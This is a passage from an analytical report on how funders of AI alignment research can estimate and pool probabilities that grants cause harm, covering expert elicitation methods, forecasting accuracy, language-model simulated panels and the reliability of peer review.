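"No limit" means the record would be unsurprising even if every project did harm. The last column may be the most realistic for alignment grants, because a funder would hear about a break-in but might never learn that a company had used a grantee's paper to train a more capable model. If AISI's 60 projects all appear harmless in three years, and AISI would notice one harmful project in ten, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 49%.

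Assuming that the grants are independent is also generous. The LTFF manager pointed out that a fund's grants tend to be based on the same view of the world, so one mistake can spoil many of them. If 30 grants all support the same approach to alignment, and that approach turns out mainly to help companies build stronger models, then all 30 are harmful. They therefore provide little more evidence about that danger than a single grant would.

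A funder could get a larger sample by pooling its records with other funders', which is clearly worth doing, or by counting a wider range of projects. Counting a wider range lowers the calculated limit, but 50 harmless grants for mathematical theory are very weak evidence about a proposal to train language models. With five close matches and 50 loose ones, the reviewer should report both limits, 45% for the close matches alone and 5.3% for all 55 projects, and explain which projects went into each.

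Even a low rate of harmful grants wouldn't show that a programme had done good overall, because the rate doesn't account for the size of the harm. The manager also worried that one unexpectedly bad grant could cancel out the good that all the others had done. If a programme's first 99 grants each do one unit of good, a review at that point will find nothing wrong. If the hundredth then does 200 units of harm, the harm rate is only 1%, but the programme has done 101 units more harm than good.

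## Asking reviewers for probabilities of harm

A funder that can't calculate how often alignment grants backfire has to rely on somebody's judgement when it decides on the next one. Elicitation is a set procedure for obtaining that judgement from experts as probabilities. Nuclear regulators use it to estimate the risks of power plants, and ecologists use it for threatened species they have little data on. It can't create knowledge that nobody has, but it can get reviewers to answer the same question, and to do so before they hear the most senior person's opinion.

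### Turning a worry into a question

Two reviewers can both write "this could advance capabilities" when one means a 2% chance and the other means 60%. Nothing that happens later could prove either of them wrong. To get a forecast, the funder has to settle when someone will check, what they will compare the result with, and how they will decide. For H1, the row on faster general capability in the invented proposal's effects table, it might write:

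> Suppose the fund awards this grant. Three years after the award, will the panel judge it more likely than not that a developer on the attached list used the team's method, or a version built on it, to train a released model; that the method raised the model's average score on the attached general benchmarks by at least two percentage points; and that the developer made this gain at least six months sooner than it would have without the grant?

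This wording is clumsy, but shorter versions go wrong. If reviewers were asked only whether a leading developer would use a method of this kind within three years, they could honestly answer 90%, because the company in the example would probably be using its own version by then anyway. The last clause removes that problem. The panel can't check it directly, but it can look at when competitors started similar work. If the panel still can't tell, the funder should leave those forecasts unscored.

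*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) first estimates the risk without AI, then how much AI adds. A funder could likewise ask reviewers for the probability of a harm with and without the grant and take the difference. This suits H2, where a disaster either happens or doesn't, but not H1, where a gain that arrives a year early may make no difference by the third year.

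Specialists can misunderstand even a short question. In a pilot study for *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with a language model's help. The experts had to assume that a particular hacking puzzle was the hardest one the model could solve. Some wanted to know whether the model could solve it every time or only once, how good the victim's defences were, and how long the criminals had. The researchers later discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, recommends that at least two specialists, preferably from outside the panel, check the draft questions. A funder could arrange this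 cheaply.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. Its developers began with biosecurity problems for the Australian government, and much of their advice is about keeping the cost down.

The organisers first recruit a varied group. Hemming and colleagues suggest 10 to 20 people, although they cite evidence that accuracy improves little beyond 6 to 12. Age, publications and reputation are poor predictors of who will judge well. Past performance on similar questions is the best predictor, but organisers rarely have records of it. They should therefore accept anyone who can understand the questions and look for people who think differently from each other. For H1, the group might include alignment researchers and someone who has trained commercial models.

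**Investigate.** Each reviewer works alone and may consult any source or person except the other reviewers. To estimate the probability of a single event, the reviewer gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess. The best guess comes last because people who start with one tend to stay close to it. The word "plausible" discourages useless answers such as "between 0 and 100%".

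If the answer is a quantity, the reviewer adds a fourth number, which is how confident they are that the truth lies inside the range. Hemming and colleagues leave this out for probabilities, since it would mean asking for a probability about a probability. Suppose a reviewer thinks that four outside researchers will move to the invented team's topic, with a range of 1 to 10, and is 60% confident in that range. Another reviewer's range may carry 90% confidence, so the analyst converts both to the same level, say 80%, by stretching or shrinking each side in proportion:

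lower limit = 4 − (4 − 1) × 80/60 = 0

upper limit = 4 + (10 − 4) × 80/60 = 12.

This is only a rough adjustment to make the ranges comparable, and reviewers can correct it later.

In the **Discuss** step, the facilitator shows everyone the answers under codenames, picks out contrasting ones and asks what could make the true value high or low. Reviewers compare evidence and check whether they understood the question in the same way, but they don't need to reach consensus. Hemming and colleagues advise holding back background data until this stage, because any number people see beforehand influences their estimates, even an irrelevant one.

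**Estimate.** Reviewers answer again, privately.

**Aggregate.** The analyst combines the reviewers' second answers by formula, usually by taking separate plain averages of the lows, the highs and the best guesses, and reports the individual answers alongside the combined ones.

Hemming and colleagues illustrate this with an estimate of how many crown-of-thorns starfish live on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round the average was 10.16 because of one expert; everyone else had said 0.50 or less. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers, including the outlier, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. The discussion helped, but the median of the first-round answers would already have been 0.50 or less.

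Preparing the protocol takes two weeks to four months, the elicitation itself takes two to six weeks, and reviewers tire after 15 to 20 questions in a day. If AISI had wanted five probabilities for each of its 101 shortlisted proposals, a single group would have needed 25 to 34 days to answer, though several groups could have shared the work. The malware pilot was much faster. It allowed 15 minutes per question, with seven and a half to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. At that pace, the five rows of the invented proposal would take an hour and a quarter. Murray and colleagues list the short deliberation among their study's weaknesses, but an hour's call is probably the realistic choice for most funders.

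### Weighting the experts, or making them agree

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that tests experts before asking them the real questions. The test questions come from the experts' own field, and the analyst already knows the answers. For each question, experts give a median and a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the true value. If an expert does this well on 20 questions, about 18 of the true values should fall inside the ranges and about 10 should be above the medians. The analyst scores each expert on this match and on how narrow the ranges are, because enormous ranges would contain the true values even if the expert knew little. Experts with better scores get more weight on the real questions, and some get none.

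Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 530 experts' answers to 580 test questions. Combining the experts' whole distributions with equal weight, then taking the median of the result, gave predictions 46% better than the simplest method, which combines their medians with equal weight. Adding weights for performance raised the improvement to 65%. A group without test questions could therefore still have had much of the gain by collecting ranges as well as best guesses. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge related evidence against IDEA's practice of averaging the limits of ranges, but keep it mainly because it is quick and experts understand it.

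These results are for quantities, such as a cost or a number of fish. H1 is a yes-or-no event, and an expert's range for its probability is not a distribution over outcomes, so the funder can't expect the same improvement. The funder would also have to write the test questions. One question could be how many of 50 well-known papers on training methods from 2022 had been used openly by a leading developer within three years. An assistant could look up the answer, and the question is close enough to H1 to be informative. Writing ten of these for every area of alignment research would be a lot of work, though a large funder could reuse them.

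The Sheffield framework, developed by statisticians at the University of Sheffield, ends with one agreed distribution. Experts make private judgements and discuss them, much as in IDEA. The facilitator then asks them to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. Agreement is easier because nobody has to hold that view themselves. A single distribution with a shared explanation is valuable when a regulator needs one input for a model. But a funder's board that saw only this distribution would not learn how worried each reviewer was. A reviewer who put the probability of harm at 60% might accept 15% as the impartial observer's view.

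Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, observe that most practitioners have to balance best practice against practical constraints. For grants, the IDEA protocol with a handful of test questions looks like the best compromise, because it can be run remotely at low cost and keeps the dissenting answers.

### How accurate are the answers?

The main trial of IDEA was a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency started in 2011. The questions were about world politics and had clear answers within a fairly short time. According to Hemming and colleagues, adding one discussion made the forecasts more accurate, and people's earlier performance helped identify the most valuable experts. The protocol's developers did much of this research themselves, but they could at least score the forecasts against what happened.

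A tournament on larger dangers is closer to a funder's problem. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, gathered 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) to answer 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The institute reports on the 38 questions with known outcomes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. Specialists and superforecasters did about equally well, and neither group beat a simple rule that nothing would change or that trends would continue.

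Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. On four measures, specialists had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability. All four outcomes came from the same wave of progress, so the forecasting errors are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. Still, H1 depends on how quickly developers can use a new idea, and a panel of cautious generalists might well guess too low.

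### Panels on AI risk

The malware pilot shows how much experts can disagree about AI even with the same information. Murray and colleagues used five puzzles from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The fastest human team had needed 7 minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. The experts learned that professional forecasters put criminals' chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of early 2025. For a model that could solve everything in Cybench, their estimates ranged from 40% to 65%.

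The experts worked in two groups, with people from the same organisation split between them. On the second-hardest puzzle, the three people left in Group A first answered 40%, 55% and 60%, and the two left in Group B answered 32% and 35%. After discussion, Group A's answers were 55%, 60% and 60%, and both of Group B's were 33%. Discussion narrowed the range of answers within each group but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 percentage points to 25. Group A had come to think that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model, while Group B had come to think that the puzzles were too tidy to show much about real malware.

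A result from five people proves nothing about experts in general. It is still a good reason for a funder to keep the first-round answers and, for an important grant, to run two groups, since either group alone would have looked reassuringly united.

Later in the year Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine experts estimated the numbers for one of the models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as how many attackers there would be, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't go above 100%. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. The researchers recommend against using their exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that critics could find the particular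 number they disagreed with, which is also a good reason for a funder to write its numbers down.

The largest exercise so far is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, 272 experts gave estimates for 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, reading each other's reasons between rounds. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as usual. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deception or designing weapons.

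These figures are hard to use because the definition of catastrophe included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The financial threshold is much easier to meet than the one for deaths, so people's answers may depend on which harm they had in mind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm. Their scale also seems to leave a gap between "severe" losses, which stop at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which start at $100 billion.

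The confidence interval for the figure on dangerous capabilities, 16.9–26.4%, shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not where the true risk probably lies. A footnote describes the results as expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Asking 272 people instead of nine gives a more representative picture of expert belief, but it doesn't make a vague question more precise.

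### Could language models do it?

Finding even five suitable reviewers for every proposal is hard, so several researchers have tried using language models instead. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had a model play five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. In the full procedure, each simulated expert gives an estimate with reasons, reads an anonymous summary of the others' responses, and then revises its estimate.

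To check accuracy, they used a single round of estimates on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of security tasks and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. Two leading models of the time, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for averaging the other agents' results. The correlation between estimates and true values was 0.91 to 0.98. But the characters' plausible ranges contained the truth only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, so their best guesses were much more trustworthy than their stated uncertainty.

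Filling a gap in a table of known scores is also much easier than judging whether a company will adopt a method that doesn't exist yet. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the malware pilot as a harder comparison. GPT-5.1's answers differed from Group A's by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. This shows only that the model reasoned like Group A, and nobody knows which group was right.

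Characters played by the same model tend to give similar estimates, so five of them shouldn't count as five reviewers. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated one of the later cyber estimates, different characters on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by 0.5 after discussion. The same character on two different models differed by 4.8 points at first and by 4.4 after discussion. A funder that wants varied estimates should therefore use several models and keep the answers they give before discussion.

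Their most useful finding for a funder was that unclear wording can lead to wrong estimates. For one question about ransom payments, the briefing gave both a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the characters multiplied the two, although they were supposed to estimate the amount paid when a victim did pay. The mistake was obvious from their reasoning, and a clearer question fixed it. A funder could test every draft question on a few models this way before it takes up human reviewers' time.

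AI systems have also become good at ordinary forecasting. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, statistically a tie (p = 0.935). They had won by 1.25 points in the spring and by 20.03 a year before that. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points, so adding more forecasters doesn't help if most of them are poor.

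On a separate test, the institute behind the 2022 tournament found several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). But the human forecasts dated from 2024, and the comparison relied on extrapolating from them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to this comparison in *Not So Fast*. It also said that the Metaculus professionals had always won by a large margin, which the two latest seasons contradict. Its point about time is stronger, because Metaculus questions resolve within months, while H1 resolves in three years, if it ever does. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the number of cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter as a typical question. A bot's forecast is worth adding to the list of answers, particularly for the parts of a question that depend on public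 facts, but it shouldn't replace the panel.

### When nobody finds out what happened

Reviewers are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Checking this requires seeing the outcomes, but many harms from research never come to light, and the most serious ones might happen only once. A critic can therefore fairly object that the probabilities are just opinions expressed as numbers.

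Part of this objection is an old doubt about whether a unique event can have a probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that many people share this doubt, while others answer that every event is unique in some way. Forecasters have shown that they can get better at predicting one-off political events, such as elections, whose results everyone can see. The trouble with H1 is that the funder might never learn whether it happened, not that it is unique.

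A funder can ask about earlier signs of harm that do resolve. For H1, it could ask whether the method will raise general scores in the team's own tests within a year, and whether a leading developer's researchers will cite it within two. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried participants put the chance at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. This is a good way to find out what people disagree about, but reviewers must still judge how likely the harm is given the sign, and the malware pilot suggests that they can differ widely on that. Everyone in the pilot had to assume the same result on the puzzles, and the two groups still drew very different conclusions about crime.

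Test questions are another partial answer, and Hemming and colleagues recommend them for this situation. They can expose a reviewer who is very overconfident, but they are less useful for settling disputes about distant dangers. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so picking the best short-term forecasters would not have favoured either side. Short-term skill may still help with long-term questions, but nobody can tell yet because nobody knows who is right about those.

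A panel's verdict, as in the wording for H1, gives the funder something to score, but reviewers who forecast it are partly predicting the panel's mistakes. Suppose a reviewer thinks that H1 has a 20% chance of happening, that the panel would recognise it only half the time, and that the panel would wrongly report it in 2% of the other cases. The chance of a positive verdict is then

0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 11.6%.

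If the funder treats 11.6% as the chance of harm, it will underestimate that chance by nearly half. It could ask reviewers for both the probability of the verdict and the probability of the event, then score the first and use the second. This example is invented and simplified, and I assume in it that the panel gets H1 right.

Lorenz and Fritz suggest a check that doesn't require waiting three years for outcomes. Any good estimator should respond to relevant evidence, so they removed information and checked whether the estimates got worse. When they hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates no longer correlated with the truth. A funder could give half its reviewers a version of a proposal with an extra laboratory result, such as a clear rise in general ability, and see whether their estimates for H1 go up. If they don't, the reviewers probably aren't using the evidence. Reviewers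 who fail this test are easy to identify, but those who pass may still give wrong estimates.

### Very small probabilities

All of this gets harder when the chance of harm is well below 1%. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a disaster doesn't happen, a reviewer who said 1% scores 0.0001 and one who said 0.1% scores 0.000001. That difference is tiny compared with those on ordinary questions, where saying 60% instead of 40% changes the score by 0.2. Yet if the disaster would do 10,000 units of harm, the two forecasts imply expected losses of 100 units and 10 units.

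Habits that win forecasting contests may be wrong for estimating small probabilities of harm. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports a survey of bot makers which found that the practice most closely linked to success among winning bots was capping predictions so that they never came too close to 0 or 100%. This is sensible for questions about car deliveries, but a bot that never goes below 2% can't distinguish a 2% danger from a one-in-a-million danger.

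*Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests wording such as "1 in x" and comparisons between events. Most people can say whether a harm is more or less likely than a familiar accident, even if "0.03%" means little to them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes broad bands, such as one in 1,000 to one in 100, instead of exact figures for rare or new dangers. This is more honest, but the expected harm is ten times higher at the top of that band than at the bottom, and the funder has to be able to decide despite that range.

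Breaking an event into steps often helps as well. H2, on false reassurance, requires a developer to rely on the method, then to release a flawed model because it passed, and then the flaw to do serious harm. If a reviewer gives these 25%, 40% and 50%, each on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, the result is

0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 5%.

Written out like this, the 50% looks high, and another reviewer might argue for 10%, which would bring H2 down to 1%. Debating that guess is much more useful than debating whether 5% "feels right". However, errors in the guesses multiply. If all three guesses are twice as high as they should be, the true answer is about 0.6%, and if all three are half what they should be, it is 40%. The example still uses 5% for H2.

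### Combining five answers

After their discussion, the five reviewers of the invented proposal give H1 probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 60%. The funder needs one number for its calculation, and that number can double depending on the rule it uses to combine the five estimates.

The median is the middle answer, 10%. It suits a group in which one or two people may have misread the question or made a mistake, because an extreme answer can't move it much. It also worked well in the 2022 tournament. But it ignores how far away the other answers are. If the most worried reviewer said 95% instead of 60%, the median would still be 10%.

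The mean is 20.4%, and 12 of those points come from the reviewer who said 60%. Using the mean makes sense if the reviewers have different theories of how the world works and the funder thinks each is equally likely to be right. For example, if one reviewer believes that developers copy every useful academic method and the others believe that developers hardly read the literature, the funder should give the 60% a full fifth of the weight. The mean works badly when the highest answer is a mistake. It can work even worse when experts estimate quantities instead of probabilities. Cooke (2026) found in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that experts' errors are occasionally enormous, and used simulated data to show that averages of such numbers may never settle on a stable value, however many experts take part.

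The geometric mean of odds falls between the two. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% becomes 10/90, or 0.111. The analyst multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back:

(2/98 × 5/95 × 10/90 × 25/75 × 60/40)^(1/5) = 0.143

0.143 / (1 + 0.143) = 12.5%.

All five answers affect this figure, and because the rule combines odds, raising an answer from 2% to 5% changes the figure more than raising it from 50% to 60%. That seems right, since the first change more than doubles the probability of harm. The rule also gives the same result whether the reviewers update on new evidence before or after the analyst combines their answers. Suppose a laboratory test gives a result that is twice as likely if H1 is going to happen as if it isn't. That doubles each reviewer's odds, and the pooled probability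 rises to 22.2% in either order. With the mean, the answer is 29.3% if the reviewers update first and 33.9% if the analyst combines first.

The rule is weakest when a reviewer's answer is very close to zero or 100%. The table shows what happens if one reviewer gives a more extreme answer.

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 60% | 10% | 20.4% | 12.5% |
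| The 60% becomes 95% | 10% | 27.4% | 19.2% |
| The 2% becomes 0.01% | 10% | 20.0% | 4.7% |

One reviewer who is overconfident that nothing will go wrong can cut the pooled figure by more than half, and an answer of exactly zero would make it zero. A funder that uses this rule should set a minimum probability and require a reason from anyone who wants to go below it. It should also choose its rule before it sees any answers. Otherwise, people could argue for the median or the mean depending on which supports their view of the proposal.

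For H1 the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable choice. Nobody gave an answer near zero, and the reviewers all read the same proposal and differ mostly in how strongly they take its evidence. The funder should keep the five original answers too, since 12.5% is a figure that none of the reviewers gave. The same procedure produces the other probabilities in the example:

| Effect | Pooled probability |
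|---|---|
| B1. Adoption for oversight | 20% |
| B2. Useful negative results | 50% |
| H1. Faster general capability | 12.5% |
| H2. False reassurance | 5% |
| H3. Diverted researchers | 30% |

H3 is by far the most likely harm, and probably the least serious. Adding the probabilities of the three harms would not give the probability of backfire, because some of the harms may happen together and backfire also depends on the benefits.

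## How far reviewers agree, and what an average score conceals

The five reviewers of the invented proposal gave H1, faster general capability, probabilities from 2% to 60%, even after discussing it. Reviewers also disagree widely about ordinary scientific merit, so this spread may not mean that the funder chose its reviewers badly. Funders usually deal with such disagreement by averaging the scores.

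### How researchers measure agreement

Inter-rater reliability is how closely independent reviewers of the same proposals agree. Researchers often express it as an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals:

r = variance between proposals / (variance between proposals + variance from everything else).

"Everything else" includes differences in how strict reviewers are, how they read the criteria, and how tired they were. An r of 1 means all reviewers give a proposal the same score, and an r of 0 means one reviewer's score doesn't help predict another's.

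For yes-or-no verdicts, researchers often use kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers each flag 5 of 100 proposals as dangerous, and only one proposal is on both lists. They agree on 92 proposals, the one that both flagged and the 91 that neither did. But two people flagging 5% at random would agree on about 90.5. Kappa divides the reviewers' improvement over chance (1.5 points) by the largest improvement possible (9.5 points), which gives 0.16. A funder could truthfully report 92% agreement even though its reviewers hardly agree about which proposals are dangerous.

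The measured reliability of peer review is usually low. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1991 review by Cicchetti, which found that reliability for grant proposals to the US National Science Foundation ranged from 0.18 in chemical dynamics to 0.37 in economics. For journals, *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average intraclass correlation of 0.34 and an average kappa of 0.17. Studies of more manuscripts tended to report lower reliability, so 0.34 may be an overestimate.

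Vague criteria such as "significance" explain only part of the disagreement among reviewers. The journal PLOS ONE asks reviewers to judge only whether a paper is scientifically valid, yet Teplitskiy and colleagues found a reliability of 0.19 among its neuroscience reviewers.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses almost 135,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Reviewers who were consistently out of line with their colleagues accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, and correcting every score for the reviewer's usual strictness would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications. Specialists disagreed with each other about 15% more than other reviewers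 did, possibly because they noticed more to disagree about.

### The trouble with studying only good proposals

The most discouraging results come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reproduced the agency's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications, and found no agreement about quality. The reviewers also differed in how they converted criticisms into scores. Each was consistent, but two reviewers who found the same number of weaknesses might give quite different scores.

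In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) report a larger experiment in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. They estimated that the average score from three reviewers, the usual number at the NIH, has a reliability of 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 takes 12 reviewers. Reaching 0.5 on a project's significance takes 17 to 21. Reviewers agreed more about the investigator, perhaps because publications are easy to count.

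These two studies have the same statistical weakness. Every proposal in them had won NIH funding, although half of those in the larger study did so only after revision. The intraclass correlation depends on how much the proposals differ, so it falls when researchers leave out the bad ones. Suppose differences in quality contribute 34 units of variance and reviewers' errors contribute 66, for a reliability of 0.34. Among the best proposals, differences in quality might contribute only 8.5 units. Reliability then falls to 8.5/74.5, or 0.11, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

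In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) used real scores to show that estimates of reviewer reliability depend on which proposals are included. Across the full range of applications to the NIH and to the American Institute of Biological Sciences, the average score from about three reviewers had a reliability above 0.6. When they kept only the top proposals, a reliability estimate of zero became quite likely. They concluded that a zero from such a sample is no evidence that peer review is arbitrary.

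The objection holds for peer review as a whole, but it is less reassuring to a funder with a shortlist. AISI's panel had to choose 60 proposals from 101 that had already passed one round of selection. Such a panel has to distinguish good proposals from each other, and the studies of funded applications suggest that this is very hard.

Reviewers can also agree closely without distinguishing between proposals. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among experts assessing European research fellowships, and suggests that this may be partly because the proposals were strong and the scores generally high. Among the four Norwegian funders, the one whose reviewers gave the closest scores also had the lowest reliability, because most of its applications got similar marks.

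Machine learning is closer to alignment research than medicine is. Its largest conference, NeurIPS, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on about a quarter of these papers. Each accepted fewer than one paper in four, so each rejected more than half the papers that the other accepted. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on about 35%. In 2021, when the conference was several times larger, the two committees disagreed on 23%. The organisers estimated that a fresh review would have changed about half the list of accepted papers, and warned that accepting fewer papers would make the process more arbitrary.

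These studies measure agreement about merit. *Criteria for assessing grant applications* (Hug and Aeschbach, 2020) gathers 12 studies of what grant reviewers look for and sorts the answers into 15 criteria, such as originality, clarity and feasibility. Possible harm from the results is not among them. The closest item is research ethics, which covers matters such as the treatment of participants.

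Reviewers could agree more or less about harm than they do about merit. H1 depends on what other people will do with the research, much as significance does, and the NIH reviewers found significance especially hard to judge. But reviewers may agree more easily on faults than on strengths. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of that gap is arithmetic, since two careless reviewers who reject nearly everything will often agree on a rejection by chance. A funder that starts collecting harm scores should have several people independently score the same 30 or 40 proposals, then calculate reliability from those scores.

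### What more reviewers can fix

Averaging helps because reviewers' separate errors partly cancel. If k reviewers make independent errors, the variance due to error in their average is 1/k of what it is for one reviewer. The reliability of the average is then

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of a single reviewer. This is the Spearman–Brown formula. If r is 0.34, three reviewers give 0.61, five give 0.72, and it takes eight to pass 0.8. The gains shrink quickly, and the price of each reviewer doesn't. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that the Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

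A funder cares less about reliability than about picking the right proposals. In *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, Bartoš and Martinková (2022) worked out how the two are connected. They assume that a score is a proposal's true quality plus random error, and that quality and error both follow a bell curve. At the NIH, with about 2.8 reviewers per application and funding for the top 18%, about 40% of the chosen applications would not belong in the true top 18%. Most of these mistakes are near the cut-off, where choosing the wrong proposal matters little.

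If a funder accepts exactly half of its proposals, the same assumptions give a short formula. The share of funded proposals that don't belong in the better half is

1/2 − arcsin(√R) / π,

with the angle in radians. For three reviewers and an R of 0.61, this comes to 22%. For eight reviewers it is still 15%.

All of this assumes that reviewers make separate mistakes. If they all underestimate how quickly developers adopt new methods, they will all score H1 too low, and averaging will leave the mistake untouched. Worse, the intraclass correlation counts a shared mistake as agreement. Suppose that, of the 0.34 that reviewers have in common, 0.24 reflects true quality and 0.10 reflects a misconception that makes them all overrate some proposals and underrate others. The table compares this with a panel whose errors are all separate:

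| Reviewers | Reliability | Wrong choices, separate errors | Wrong choices, shared misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 30% | 34% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 22% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.72 | 18% | 25% |
| 8 | 0.80 | 15% | 23% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 4% | 19% |

Even with a hundred reviewers, the panel with the misconception gets almost one choice in five wrong. Its reliability is 0.98, the same as the other panel's, so the funder can't discover the problem by measuring agreement.

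Reviewers from one small field are likely to share misconceptions. Teplitskiy and colleagues studied 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts and found that reviewers gave higher scores to authors who were closer to them in the network of co-authors, by about 0.11 points per step on a scale from 1 to 4. This is probably because researchers who are close in this network belong to the same school of thought and find the same arguments convincing. Favouritism towards friends is a less likely explanation, because co-authors of co-authors also scored higher than more distant researchers. Many alignment researchers know each other and some have shared employers, so a funder should recruit a few reviewers from outside that circle, even if they agree less with the rest.

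Discussion can also create agreement without improving accuracy. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement before and after mock NIH panels met, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them. Panel members had persuaded each other, but a different panel would have reached different scores. Much the same happened in the malware pilot, where probabilities converged within each of the two groups but not between them.

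A funder can try to make each reviewer more reliable instead of adding more reviewers. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, showed a short training video to public health professors, who then used the NIH scale more accurately and agreed more with each other. But they were scoring short descriptions with known right answers, which is much easier than judging a real proposal. A later review of ten controlled trials, cited by Hesselberg and colleagues, found no clear evidence that any method of training reviewers works. Hesselberg and colleagues expect small gains from clearer criteria, worked examples and more time per review. In their data, reviewers required to read in depth disagreed about 6% less.

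Language models could serve as cheap extra reviewers. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, gave several models 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' and 0.34 with each other's, so the models may have shared misconceptions. For the 26 applications that two expert panels had scored, the panels' correlation was 0.62. The models did about as well with a title and summary as with the full proposal, which suggests that they were guessing from the topic and style.

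The test used medium-sized models that a funder can run on its own computers. These are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the test is poor evidence of how well the best ones could assess an alignment proposal. For now, the Spanish foundation La Caixa has a sensible arrangement. A model flags applications that look weak, and the foundation rejects one without full review only if two human experts also find it weak.

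### Whether better scores lead to better research

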